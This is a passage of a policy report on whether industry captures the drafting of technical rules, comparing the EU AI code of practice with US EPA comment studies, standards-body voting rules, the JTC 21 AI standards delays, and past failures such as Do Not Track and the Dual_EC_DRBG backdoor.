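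Companies may have more leverage by the time the code is next revised. Nemitz and Oueslati had urged the Commission to make the code the official measure of compliance even if companies refused to sign. The amendments of July 2026 removed the Commission's power to give the code general validity, so companies can now threaten to leave without risking that response.

### Verdicts on the disputed provisions

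In the table, "shown" would mean the evidence satisfies all three parts of Carpenter and Moss's test. "Plausible" means companies are known to have sought a change and largely got it, but the public interest or the cause is still disputed. "Unsupported" means no company is known to have requested the specific change, or the final text went against what companies wanted.

| Provision | Known company pressure | What happened to the text | Capture? |
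|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination as a compulsory risk | Google and Microsoft asked in identical words to make it optional | Made conditional in the third draft; the final code restored a duty to search for such risks | Plausible |
| Copyright checks on third-party datasets | Google and Microsoft objected to the burden of proof | Softened in the third draft, absent from the final code | Plausible |
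| Safeguards against infringing output | General opposition to the copyright measures | Softened in the third draft, firmer in the final code | Unsupported |
| Independent outside evaluation | Providers objected to a mandatory duty | Became the default, with exceptions | Unsupported |
| Common risk scale and unacceptable tier | Only general complaints about burden | Removed | Unsupported, though the text was diluted |
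| Numerical targets for testing | Only general complaints about burden | Removed because companies could game them | Unsupported |
| Exception for similar models | No known request, but reported private access at the time | Broadened after the last public round | Unsupported |
| Exemption from energy reporting | No known request | Present in the final code | Unsupported |

The evidence does not justify rating capture as "shown" for any provision. Discrimination comes closest, because the companies requested the change in writing and the next draft included it. A note from early 2025 in which the chairs accepted that discrimination met the legal definition, but dropped it to win signatures, would probably be enough to prove capture. A note from before the companies' papers, in which the chairs had already decided that discrimination did not meet the definition, would show that the companies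 did not cause the change.

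## Do written comments change technical rules?

Participants sent the drafters of the EU code more than 1,600 written submissions, but outsiders can't easily trace any of them to a change in the text. Researchers know much more about written comments in the United States, where federal agencies publish their proposals, post most of the comments they receive and explain their final rules. Many of the best studies concern the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its pollution rules are a useful comparison for AI safety rules because they turn a general legal duty into measurable limits on an activity that the regulated companies understand best.

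### Notice and comment

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency usually makes a binding rule by publishing a proposal, accepting written comments from anyone, and issuing a final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. The agency must consider the comments, and anyone affected can ask a court to strike down a rule that ignores them. For decades, courts treated a failure to answer comments as a sign that a rule was arbitrary. About ten years ago, the Supreme Court went further and described considering and responding to comments as a procedural duty under the Act itself (Levin, 2025). Agencies' explanations are no longer concise, and *Regulatory History and Judicial Review* (Phillips and Moffa, 2026) attributes their growth to doctrines that judges created.

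The duty to respond gives comments legal force, but a group that doesn't raise an objection during the comment period generally can't raise it in court later.

### Business influence before and after the proposal

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analysed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not. Businesses' influence also grew with their share of the comments.

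But comments arrive late in the process. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, followed 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution from the agency's first recorded contacts to the revisions after publication. Before the EPA published a proposal, companies and their associations contacted it informally 84 times per rule on average, by letter, by phone or in meetings, and exchanged another 86 written communications with it about formal requests for information. State regulators averaged nine contacts per rule, and public interest groups averaged 0.7.

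The comment period was nearly as lopsided. Industry filed an average of 35 comments per rule, while public interest groups filed 2.4 and commented on fewer than half of the rules. Commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA made changes in response to 13 of them. Of the significant changes, 83% weakened the rule.

The count of contacts is more reliable than the figures on changes, although the EPA had no duty to log early contacts and the record is incomplete. The EPA's explanations rarely named the industry commenters, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that industry had requested every weakening change. They couldn't reliably separate large changes from small ones, and their coders sometimes disagreed badly about how to classify a change. An agency that expects industry pressure may also propose a stricter rule than it wants. A weakened final rule would then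 still be as strict as the agency had intended.

The EPA issued 73% of these rules under court-ordered deadlines, and Wagner and colleagues believe that public interest groups brought most or all of the lawsuits that led to those deadlines. Suing over a missed deadline is cheap and nearly always succeeds, whereas disputing a coke oven's emissions requires engineers. The groups therefore had a large effect on when the rules appeared but little effect on what they contained.

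Lobbying continued after the comment period. The EPA revised about 70% of the rules at least once after publication, mostly without inviting comments again. Wagner found in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* that courts reviewed only 8% of the rules, so they did little to correct any imbalance. The White House also reviews major rules before publication. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, a study by Haeder and Yackee linked more lobbying during this review to larger changes in the rules and found that business lobbyists had an advantage.

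### Comments that receive an answer but no change

An agency can take a comment seriously in its written explanation without changing the rule. In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text, as Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) report in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies cite comments to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy.

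Regulators should reject bad arguments, so a high rejection rate isn't a failure in itself, but it does make a citation poor evidence of influence. In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro found that for rules with large economic effects, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change the substance succeeded significantly less often.

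In a 2024 survey by Topazian and colleagues, also summarised by Tran and colleagues, 115 former EPA regulators likewise said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Officials have an obvious reason to say they follow evidence, but their answer is consistent with what happens to mass campaigns, which contain little evidence.

In a mass campaign, an organisation asks its supporters to send identical or nearly identical letters. *Lost in the Flood*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, examines 1,049 campaigns during 22 EPA rulemakings between 2012 and 2017. The EPA responded to the vast majority of the campaigns, but their requests had little consistent relation to the content of the final rules. Prasad's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?* gives the average length of a campaign comment as 223 words. Environmental groups sponsored 411 of the campaigns,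 and industry sponsored 198.

A letter of 223 words can show that its sender finds a risk unacceptable, which is relevant when the agency has to make a value judgement, but it can hardly show that an emission limit rests on faulty measurements. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that agencies shouldn't dismiss such letters for using borrowed language, because companies also pay professionals to draft their comments. That is a fair argument for considering the letters in value judgements, but it doesn't make them more useful for choosing a test.

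*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026), the most detailed study, looks at individual obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties, instead of whole rules. It used AI to extract 12,243 proposed obligations from EPA rules and to match comments to them. The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. The difference between obligations within the same rule was too uncertain to distinguish from chance, so the overall gap may arise because heavily discussed rules change more.

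Commenters in the sample addressed only 684 of the obligations, while the EPA revised roughly 6,300. At least about nine in ten revisions therefore affected obligations that none of these commenters had discussed. Internal review, lawsuits and the White House could all explain such revisions. This comparison probably understates the role of comments, though, because the count of revisions includes minor edits and only 32% of the comments on the selected rules were usable. That was partly because many commenters had put their arguments in attachments, where organisations often put their detailed objections.

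### Information capture

Wendy Wagner, who led the air pollution study, theorized in a 2010 article that regulated companies can gain control over a decision through the volume and complexity of the information they supply. She called this "information capture".

An agency has to accept every comment it receives. A company that knows its own equipment can raise dozens of detailed objections. Officials have to check each one because it is a possible ground for a lawsuit, and they may find it easier to soften a provision than to defend it. Other groups then have to understand both the proposal and the objections before they can comment usefully. If they lack the resources to do this, they drop out, and officials hear from only one side.

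Suppose a regulator proposes a new safety test and a company files 600 pages containing 40 objections. If an engineer takes two days to check each objection, the regulator needs 80 days of engineering time to check them all. A charity that has only ten days can check five. Even if all 40 objections are honest, nobody outside industry and government will answer the other 35.

Some organisations appear to file large amounts of material on purpose. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which individuals mostly sent mass comments with little new information, while organised interests sent massive comments that seemed designed for "packing the record" before a lawsuit. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture depends on intent. A company that adds detail to exhaust everyone else is attempting capture, but one that merely answers the agency's questions thoroughly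 is not, even if the effect on a small charity is the same.

### Evidence in comments on AI policy

Tran and colleagues tested part of this theory in AI policy. They identified 40 dockets on AI, the public files in which agencies collect comments, from ten federal agencies. Each had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. Some dockets were for proposed rules, and others were for requests for information.

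The dockets held 13,698 comments. The researchers removed submissions under two pages, duplicates, supplementary documents and files without readable text, which left 2,664 substantive comments. They used a language model to extract the citations. It found between 81% and 90% of the citations that human annotators found, depending on the type. The researchers then compared groups of commenters, adjusting for comment length because longer comments tend to cite more.

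The table gives the number of citations relative to a business comment of equal length.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 |

A comment of typical length had about four citations if it came from a business and nearly ten if it came from a university. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at about three times the rate of businesses. Because these associations often represent the same businesses, companies may leave the legal argument to them.

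Companies also did not differ reliably from other groups in how often they cited their own work. About half of the business comments included a self-citation. Just 38 organisations made 55% of all self-citations, and they included 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses and nine universities.

In these results, companies' comments had fewer citations than those of every other type of organisation. This counts against one form of capture, in which companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with more documented research than anyone else can supply. If companies were doing this in AI policy, their comments should have had the most citations, especially to research.

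Other forms of capture remain possible, including much of what Wagner described. Tran and colleagues adjusted for length, which removed part of the volume that her theory is about. If a company files 40 pages with 20 citations and a charity files ten pages with 12, the charity cites more than twice as much per page, but the company gives officials four times as much to read. A comment can also be highly technical without citing anything, for instance if a developer describes its own unpublished test results. Nobody outside the company could check those results, which would make them more useful for capture than a journal article. The study also doesn't cover meetings, lobbying or other contacts outside the comment file, where the EPA evidence shows the largest imbalance.

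Tran and colleagues call civil society organisations "honest brokers", a term from science policy for experts who widen the range of options that a decision-maker considers. They base this on the variety of sources the organisations cited. The label is too generous, because the researchers did not examine what the citations were for, and a campaign group can cite 40 varied sources that all support its own position.

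The study has other limits. It doesn't measure influence, because many of the dockets have not led to regulation. The researchers don't know what most of the cited websites contain. They may have missed some technical material by setting aside supplementary documents, though only 165 submissions had more than one attachment. They also excluded 10,452 short comments, most of them from individuals, so the results are weak evidence about the general public. One regression covers 26 dockets instead of 40, without explanation. "Business" includes every kind of company, so developers of the most advanced models might behave differently from the average.

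### Sorting thousands of comments

Even a good comment can't change a rule unless officials notice it. Officials facing thousands of submissions have to remove duplicates, work out which provision each comment concerns, group comments that make the same argument, and decide which arguments deserve an answer. Removing duplicates is mostly clerical, but deciding which arguments to answer involves a lot of discretion, and an argument left off the list of significant issues is unlikely to change anything. In an extreme case, the US communications regulator received more than 20 million comments on its rules for internet providers, some of them filed in other people's names, according to the Center for Progressive Reform.

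AI can help with the middle tasks. In May 2025 the British government reported that Consult, its tool for grouping responses by theme, had produced nearly identical results to those of officials on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. This is encouraging for summaries of what most people said, but a technical rule may depend on an objection that hardly anyone raises. Suppose the most important objection, that a proposed test would miss a dangerous ability, appears in only five of 2,000 responses. A tool that misfiled only those five would lose the objection and still be 99.75% accurate.

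Fan and Yao's study comes closer to what the drafters of a technical rule need, although they built their system for research, not for a government. Their language model examined 398,509 pairings of a comment with an obligation and judged that the comment addressed the obligation in 20,126 of them. Fan and Yao also judged 100 pairings themselves without seeing the model's answers. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the model's agreement with them was 0.82 on whether the comment addressed the obligation and about 0.70 on whether it supported the obligation, opposed it or suggested a change.

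Fan and Yao first used a simpler method, measuring how similar two texts were, to judge whether a revision had changed the substance of an obligation or only its wording. It did much worse at this different task, agreeing with human readers at only 0.14, because replacing "must" with "may" removes a duty but leaves the sentence almost unchanged. Anyone using software to look for dilution between drafts would need a better method.

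Fan and Yao also did not measure how many relevant comments their system missed. Before the language model processed any pairings of comments and obligations, a software filter discarded those it rated too different in meaning. Missed comments are the most serious error for drafters, because a person can correct a comment in the wrong category but will never see one the system discarded. Officials could check for missed comments by reading a random sample of the discarded material.

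### Comments written by AI

Agencies and researchers usually detect mass campaigns by looking for similar wording. Tran and colleagues flagged pairs of comments whose text was more than 90% alike. In one pair, an artist and a small-business owner had sent nearly identical letters about AI companies' use of creative work. A language model can express the same complaint in 10,000 different ways, and a search for similar wording would count that campaign as 10,000 independent comments. Software that groups comments by argument should work better, though it could not show whether 10,000 people really held the view.

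Faking public support in this way would probably achieve little at the EPA, since even genuine campaigns had little effect on its rules. It could do more damage where officials go by the number of supporters, or where participants vote on which questions should be answered, as they did in the meetings on the EU code.

Long technical comments are a more serious concern. Writing 100 pages of detailed objections used to take experts weeks, which limited how many an agency received. A company can now use AI to object to every provision of a draft with little effort. The agency can use AI to summarise the objections, but someone still has to check whether claimed test results are true. References will also become a weaker sign of effort, because a language model can add dozens, including irrelevant or invented ones. The imbalance that Wagner described could therefore get worse even if reading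 took almost no time.

On the other hand, AI could help the groups that information capture shuts out. Fan and Yao suggest that civil society organisations could use tools like theirs to find the deadlines, exemptions and limits that matter most to their members. A charity with one part-time specialist could then spend its time on two important provisions instead of reading 300 pages to find them. It is hard to predict which effect will be larger, and AI cannot give a charity access to companies' unpublished data.

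### What carries over to the EU code

The American findings on early contact apply most directly to the code. Its drafters received 430 submissions before they began and 354 on the first draft, but they also met providers in a closed workshop three weeks before that draft appeared. If the EPA's experience is a guide, such meetings deserve at least as much scrutiny as the written comments, because the first draft determines what everyone else discusses.

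The findings about legal pressure apply less well to the EU code because its drafters, unlike American agencies or IPCC report authors, had no duty to answer each comment. This may have protected them from information capture. *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, argues that the American bias arises partly because agencies must answer detailed comments to satisfy the courts, and regulated firms file most of those comments. The code's chairs could set aside a 100-page objection without preparing for a lawsuit over it, though providers could still threaten not to sign.

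The missing duty was a greater disadvantage to participants who could make no such threat. An American charity whose technical objection fails can usually read the agency's reasons and decide whether to challenge them. The lack of published answers also limits what researchers can learn about the code. Love could count unsuccessful comments because agencies cite them, but the chairs published no comparable record. Fan and Yao's method requires only the comments and two versions of a text. If the AI Office released the submissions, researchers could use this method to see which changes followed heavy comment and which affected provisions that nobody had mentioned.

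## How do standards bodies settle technical disputes, and where have they failed?

Standards bodies, like American agencies, usually have to answer the comments they receive, but they decide by agreement among the participants, backed by votes. The EU chose this method for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and used the code of practice for general-purpose models. The two methods can therefore be compared under a single law.

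### From working group to ballot

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share procedural rules. Their members are national standards institutes, one per country, and many are private associations. Each subject has its own committee, and a country that commits to taking an active part in a committee is called a "P-member".

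Under the 2026 edition of the ISO/IEC rules, a standard normally goes through four stages:

1. A working group of experts writes a draft. National institutes nominate most of the experts, and approved outside organisations can send some too.
2. The committee circulates the draft for eight to sixteen weeks of comment. It must respond to every comment, and it may go through several drafts before the chair decides that there is consensus.
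3. All the national institutes vote on an "enquiry draft" over twelve weeks and can attach comments.
4. If the draft passes but needs technical changes, they vote on a final version over six weeks. A draft that needs no technical changes can go straight to publication.

ISO/IEC define consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity, but the process must try to take every view into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

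An objection counts as sustained opposition only if an important part of an affected interest maintains it in minuted meetings. The committee's leaders decide case by case which interests are affected and which parts of them are important. The leaders must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but they don't have to succeed. Objectors have no veto, though they can appeal. If it is unclear whether a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting may be enough to send it to the enquiry.

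A committee chair can treat an objection from one consumer group as minor and the same objection from several large manufacturers as sustained opposition. Outside organisations with "liaison" status cannot vote, but they can comment, and the committee must treat their comments like those of national institutes.

A draft passes either ballot if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Suppose 30 P-members vote 21 to 9 in favour (70%), and ten other countries vote 8 to 2 in favour. The draft passes the two-thirds test but still fails, because 11 of the 40 votes (27.5%) are against.

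Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. If three of the nine P-members that opposed the draft gave no technical reasons, only 8 of 37 votes would be negative, and the draft would pass. A country that thinks a standard tolerates too much danger must therefore express that judgement as a technical criticism for its vote to count. This encourages useful objections, but it also makes disagreements about values look like disagreements about measurement.

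### The European voting rules

The European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, follow similar stages. A twelve-week public enquiry, which includes a vote, normally leads to an eight-week formal vote. Under the joint CEN-CENELEC rules (2026), the technical committee must decide how to deal with each comment from the enquiry. It may skip the formal vote only if the enquiry vote was positive and it accepted no technical changes.

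The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC take account of a country's size when members vote. A CEN standard needs 55% of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the population of all countries that voted. CENELEC requires a simple majority and 71% of weighted votes. Once members approve a standard, they must adopt it nationally and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

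After a 2022 change in EU law, CEN's *Voting policy* introduced separate rules for standards that the Commission requests. CEN counts the votes on these standards twice, first for all members and then for a smaller group, essentially the members from the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area. If the two counts disagree, the smaller group's vote can decide the outcome. Germany, France and Belgium have about 36% of the EU's population, so together they could block a draft that the other 24 EU countries supported.

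### An objection that needs only an answer

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's basic protocols, has no formal members, and its working groups decide by "rough consensus" rather than by voting. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that a group must address all technical objections but need not accommodate them all.

Suppose an engineer objects that one protocol is much clumsier than another. The group agrees, but replies that it has working code similar to the clumsy one and that the elegant alternative is untested. If the chair is satisfied that the group has truly considered the objection and decided the trade-off is worthwhile, the chair can declare rough consensus even though the engineer still disagrees. The engineer should get a reasoned explanation and can appeal.

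The number of supporters matters much less at the IETF than at ISO. Resnick argues that a hundred people in favour and five against might not be rough consensus, because the five may have found an unaddressed flaw. Five in favour and a hundred against might still be rough consensus if, for instance, the hundred only repeat an objection the group has already answered. Chairs sometimes gauge opinion in the room by asking each side to hum, which is supposed to start a discussion rather than decide it.

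He also warns against "horse-trading", in which two participants each drop an objection to the other's proposal. This leaves both problems unsolved, even though the group appears to agree.

| Body | Who decides | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | National institutes | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| CEN | National institutes | 55% of votes, from countries with 65% of the voting countries' population |
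| CENELEC | National institutes | A simple majority, and 71% of weighted votes |
| IETF | The working group's chair, subject to appeal | A judgement that the group has properly answered the objections |

Rough consensus is attractive for technical disputes because a large company cannot win merely by sending more people. But it relies heavily on the chair, and Resnick's guide describes an ideal. He wrote it partly because the IETF's decisions increasingly looked like votes.

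It also works best for objections that have a technical answer, such as whether two programs exchange data correctly. If someone objects that a model is too dangerous to release, the group could reply carefully and declare the matter closed, but it would still have used the chair's judgement to settle a question of values.

### The European committee for AI standards

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems. The work went to JTC 21, a joint committee the two bodies had set up in 2021. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A company that follows the resulting standards can gain the presumption of conformity that the code lacks.

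The first deadline was April 2025. But legislators were still negotiating the Act when the Commission made its request, and the final text came out only in July 2024. The committee had about nine months to work from the final law, roughly as long as the code's drafters had. It also had to produce a set of connected standards, each of which had to pass a public enquiry.

JTC 21 could have relied more on existing international work. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024) reports that the committee declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC. A likely reason is that international standards on AI management mostly help organisations manage risks to their own objectives, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Writing European standards from scratch may have made them fit the law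 better, but it took longer.

### Who sits on the committee

Each country sends one delegation to JTC 21, but experts in its working groups do most of the writing. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55% of the 143 members it counted worked for companies or consultancies and only about 9% represented civil society. The American members included employees of Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google.

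CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes participation in the same committee as the widest ever in European AI standardisation. CEN and CENELEC have a special group on inclusiveness, which runs workshops and surveys and publishes newsletters. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 partner or liaison organisations, including trade unions, consumer groups and equality bodies.

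A committee can have more civil society members than any earlier one and still have a majority from business. That majority doesn't mean that companies control the votes, because national institutes cast them. But the experts in the working groups decide what the institutes vote on, and the institutes also consult companies at home. The EPA's experience with early industry contacts suggests that the drafting stage matters a great deal.

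A 2023 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found that the time required, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry kept many civil society groups away from standards work. EU funding helps a few organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment cover the cost of taking part, but a standard can take years of meetings. Even people who are paid to attend find the work hard. In March 2025, JTC 21 published a paper on how its experts could manage stress from heavy workloads, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025).

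Outsiders also can't follow the arguments as they happen. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) states that all ongoing projects are confidential, and the general rules restrict working documents to the bodies that take part. The public first sees a draft at the enquiry, after the working group has settled most of its disputes. The code's drafting was more open in this respect, since anyone could read three successive drafts.

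Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about this lack of transparency and the mix of experts on the committee. In a letter about the inquiry, the Ombudswoman wrote that the Commission had clarified how it monitored the work and how its officials took part in JTC 21 (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She found no maladministration but still asked the Commission for greater transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

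### Missed deadlines and a shorter procedure

JTC 21 missed the April 2025 deadline and then the Commission's extension to August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission again stressed the urgency of the "long-overdue standards" at the committee's Copenhagen meeting that November.

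By then, the boards that oversee technical work at CEN and CENELEC had intervened twice. On 30 September 2025, they paused new projects unconnected to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). In mid-October, they adopted two more controversial measures:

- They asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The full working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments.
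- They decided to skip the formal vote if a draft did well in the public enquiry. The committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, after publishing the first.

The second measure lets a committee publish a standard before fixing problems raised in the enquiry. Suppose a hospital network points out that a proposed accuracy test misses errors affecting children. Under the normal rules, the committee has to decide what to do about the comment, and if it accepts a technical change, it must hold a formal vote on the revised text. Under the exceptional rules, it can publish the flawed test and fix it later. CEN-CENELEC call the measure temporary, and the enquiry does remain open to all stakeholders, as they say, but comments may not affect the version that companies use first.

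The European Commission provides some protection against bad standards by reviewing each published standard against the Act before listing it in the EU's Official Journal. A standard gives a presumption of conformity only after it is listed. The review should catch a clear conflict with the law, but it is less likely to catch a weak test if the Commission has fewer specialists than the committee did.

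The time saved may also be modest. Smith reports that the enquiry on the quality management standard ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. iTeh Standards' catalogue page, *Artificial intelligence*, shows that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June, so skipping the vote and the revision before it would have saved less than five months. Most of the three years since the Commission's request went into producing a text that was ready for the enquiry.

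### What existed by late 2026

CEN-CENELEC had aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Only one of the main standards was finished by October.

| Subject | Number | Stage by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent for public enquiry in May 2026 |
| Logging of a system's activity | prEN 18229-1 | Sent for public enquiry in May 2026 |
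| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Quality of datasets | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

The numbers and subjects come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. The draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is dated May 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists the logging standard's expected publication date as 30 May 2027, well past the target.

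Sources differ on when the quality management standard came out. Luxembourg's authorities already listed it as published in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says it was adopted on 12 July and entered into force on 14 October, while the European Parliamentary Research Service says it was published in October. It is unclear whether the Commission had listed it in the Official Journal by December.

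This standard covers how a company organises its work, such as who is responsible for compliance and how the company keeps its procedures up to date. It probably came first because companies can agree on those matters without agreeing on how accurate a medical system must be or how much bias is tolerable. The standards that have to cover those questions are still missing.

Legislators postponed the high-risk rules, partly because of the missing standards. Most of the rules were due to apply in August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, were due to apply in August 2027 and will now apply from 2 August 2028. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported the new dates.

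Companies that dislike the high-risk rules therefore gained 12 to 16 months because the committee was slow. That gives them a reason to slow such work down in future, though there is no good evidence they did so here. A simpler explanation is that the schedule was unrealistic. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), and the Commission had allowed less than two. JTC 21 was faster than average, finishing its first requested standard in a little over three years.

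In October 2026, the Commission proposed reforms to cut the average time to four years. The reforms would set firmer deadlines and clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications", a fallback for when full standards are not ready. A credible fallback would make delay less useful to anyone who preferred no rule. For now, delay also restricts national institutes, because a "standstill" rule bars CEN-CENELEC members from publishing a new national standard on a subject while European work on it is under way, unless they get permission or one of a few exceptions applies.

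### ISO 26000 and the missing requirements

JTC 21 has mainly been late. Other standards processes have finished their work and still not produced usable obligations.

ISO 26000, a standard on the social responsibility of companies and other organisations, is the best-known attempt to include everyone. ISO began the work in 2005 and sorted participants into six groups: industry, government, workers, consumers, non-governmental organisations, and a mixed group of researchers, consultants and others. Each country could send one expert from each group. By the end, about 450 experts from 99 countries had taken part, along with more than 200 observers and some 40 international organisations. They dealt with thousands of written comments.

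ISO published ISO 26000 in November 2010, after 66 countries had voted for it and five against. It covers subjects including human rights, working conditions, the environment and corruption, but it contains no requirements, only guidance on what organisations "should" do and never what they "shall" do. It also states that it is unsuitable for certification or for use in regulation. A company therefore cannot fail to comply with it, and can claim to follow it without having to prove anything.

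The document lacks obligations mostly because of ISO's instructions, rather than the consensus rule. ISO decided in 2004, before the experts first met, that the document would give guidance and would not be a basis for certification. Seeking consensus among six groups with very different interests helped to produce a broad text with wide support.

The two causes are connected, because promising that nothing would be binding probably made agreement much easier. Employers had less to fear from a clause on working hours that no inspector could enforce. Nobody can know whether the same six groups would have agreed on binding requirements, since ISO never asked them to. The Commission has given JTC 21 the opposite instructions, to write standards precise enough for a company to show compliance.

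### Do Not Track and the definition of tracking

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, set up a group in 2011 to standardise a privacy setting called Do Not Track. A browser would send each website a short signal that the user didn't want to be tracked. This was technically very simple, but it was hard to decide what a website had to do when it received the signal.

Privacy advocates wanted advertising companies to stop collecting data about people's movements between websites. Advertisers were willing to stop using this data to choose ads, but wanted to keep collecting it for purposes such as market research. The World Wide Web Consortium's Do Not Track working group therefore spent more than two years without agreeing on what "tracking" meant. In 2012, Microsoft made the dispute worse by announcing that its next browser would send the Do Not Track signal by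 default. Advertisers replied that a default setting did not express a user's choice, so they did not have to respect it.

W3C's rules contributed to the deadlock. The group had over a hundred participants, and its chairs tried to find a text that nobody would formally oppose, which gave each side a reason to hold out. But the rules also let the chairs settle a dispute by asking for reasoned objections to each option and choosing the option with the weakest objections, much as an IETF chair would. They used this method in 2013 to reject the advertising industry's proposal as the basis for further work. By April 2014, the group's draft standard did contain a definition, which covered collecting data about a user's activity across different contexts.

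W3C's Do Not Track specification came too late to matter. The Digital Advertising Alliance, the main American industry coalition, had left the working group in September 2013, and few websites ever honoured the signal. W3C closed the group in January 2019 because so few companies had adopted its work.

A better voting rule would not have changed this, because no law made companies obey the result. A later signal, Global Privacy Control, works in almost the same way as Do Not Track, but California requires businesses to treat it as a legally valid request not to sell personal data. In 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it of, among other things, ignoring the signal. Advertisers could abandon Do Not Track with little consequence, whereas a provider that refuses to sign the EU code still has to comply with Article 55.

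### Dual_EC_DRBG and the experts who stayed silent

Dual_EC_DRBG was a worse failure, because the process produced a precise, usable standard that was probably sabotaged. The standard specifies a way to generate the random numbers computers need to create secret keys, and anyone who can predict those numbers can read the messages.

The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve common in cryptography. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. At each step, it multiplies Q by *s* and releases most of the result as its random output. It also multiplies P by *s* to get its next secret number. An outsider who sees the output should be unable to work out *s*.

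But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. That person can take one block of output and try up to 65,536 values for the 16 bits that the generator held back. The right value gives the point *s*Q. Multiplying it by *d* gives *s*P, which yields the next secret number and lets the person predict all the generator's later output. Anyone else would have to find *d* from P and Q, which no known method could do on the computers of the time.

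The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the points without showing how it had chosen them. John Kelsey, who worked on the draft at the US standards agency NIST, asked in 2004 where Q came from. A colleague told him that the NSA had rejected generating it openly and did not want this discussed publicly. In January 2005, two cryptographers at the company Certicom filed a patent application that described how such points could serve as a secret key. ISO and IEC still included the method in an international standard that year, and NIST adopted it in 2006.

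Researchers showed publicly in 2006 that the output was measurably less random than it should be. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft demonstrated how the hidden relationship would work. The 2011 edition of the international standard still contained the method. Standards bodies withdrew it only after September 2013, when *The New York Times* reported from leaked documents that the NSA had written the standard, pushed it through the international group and eventually become its only editor.

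The procedure helped the NSA in two ways. First, consensus means the absence of sustained opposition, so silence from people who don't understand a proposal counts the same as approval from people who do. Few delegates could judge the mathematics, and some who could had reasons to say nothing. Second, members voted on a single document containing several methods. Dual_EC was much slower than the others, so a sceptic could assume that nobody would use it and let it through.

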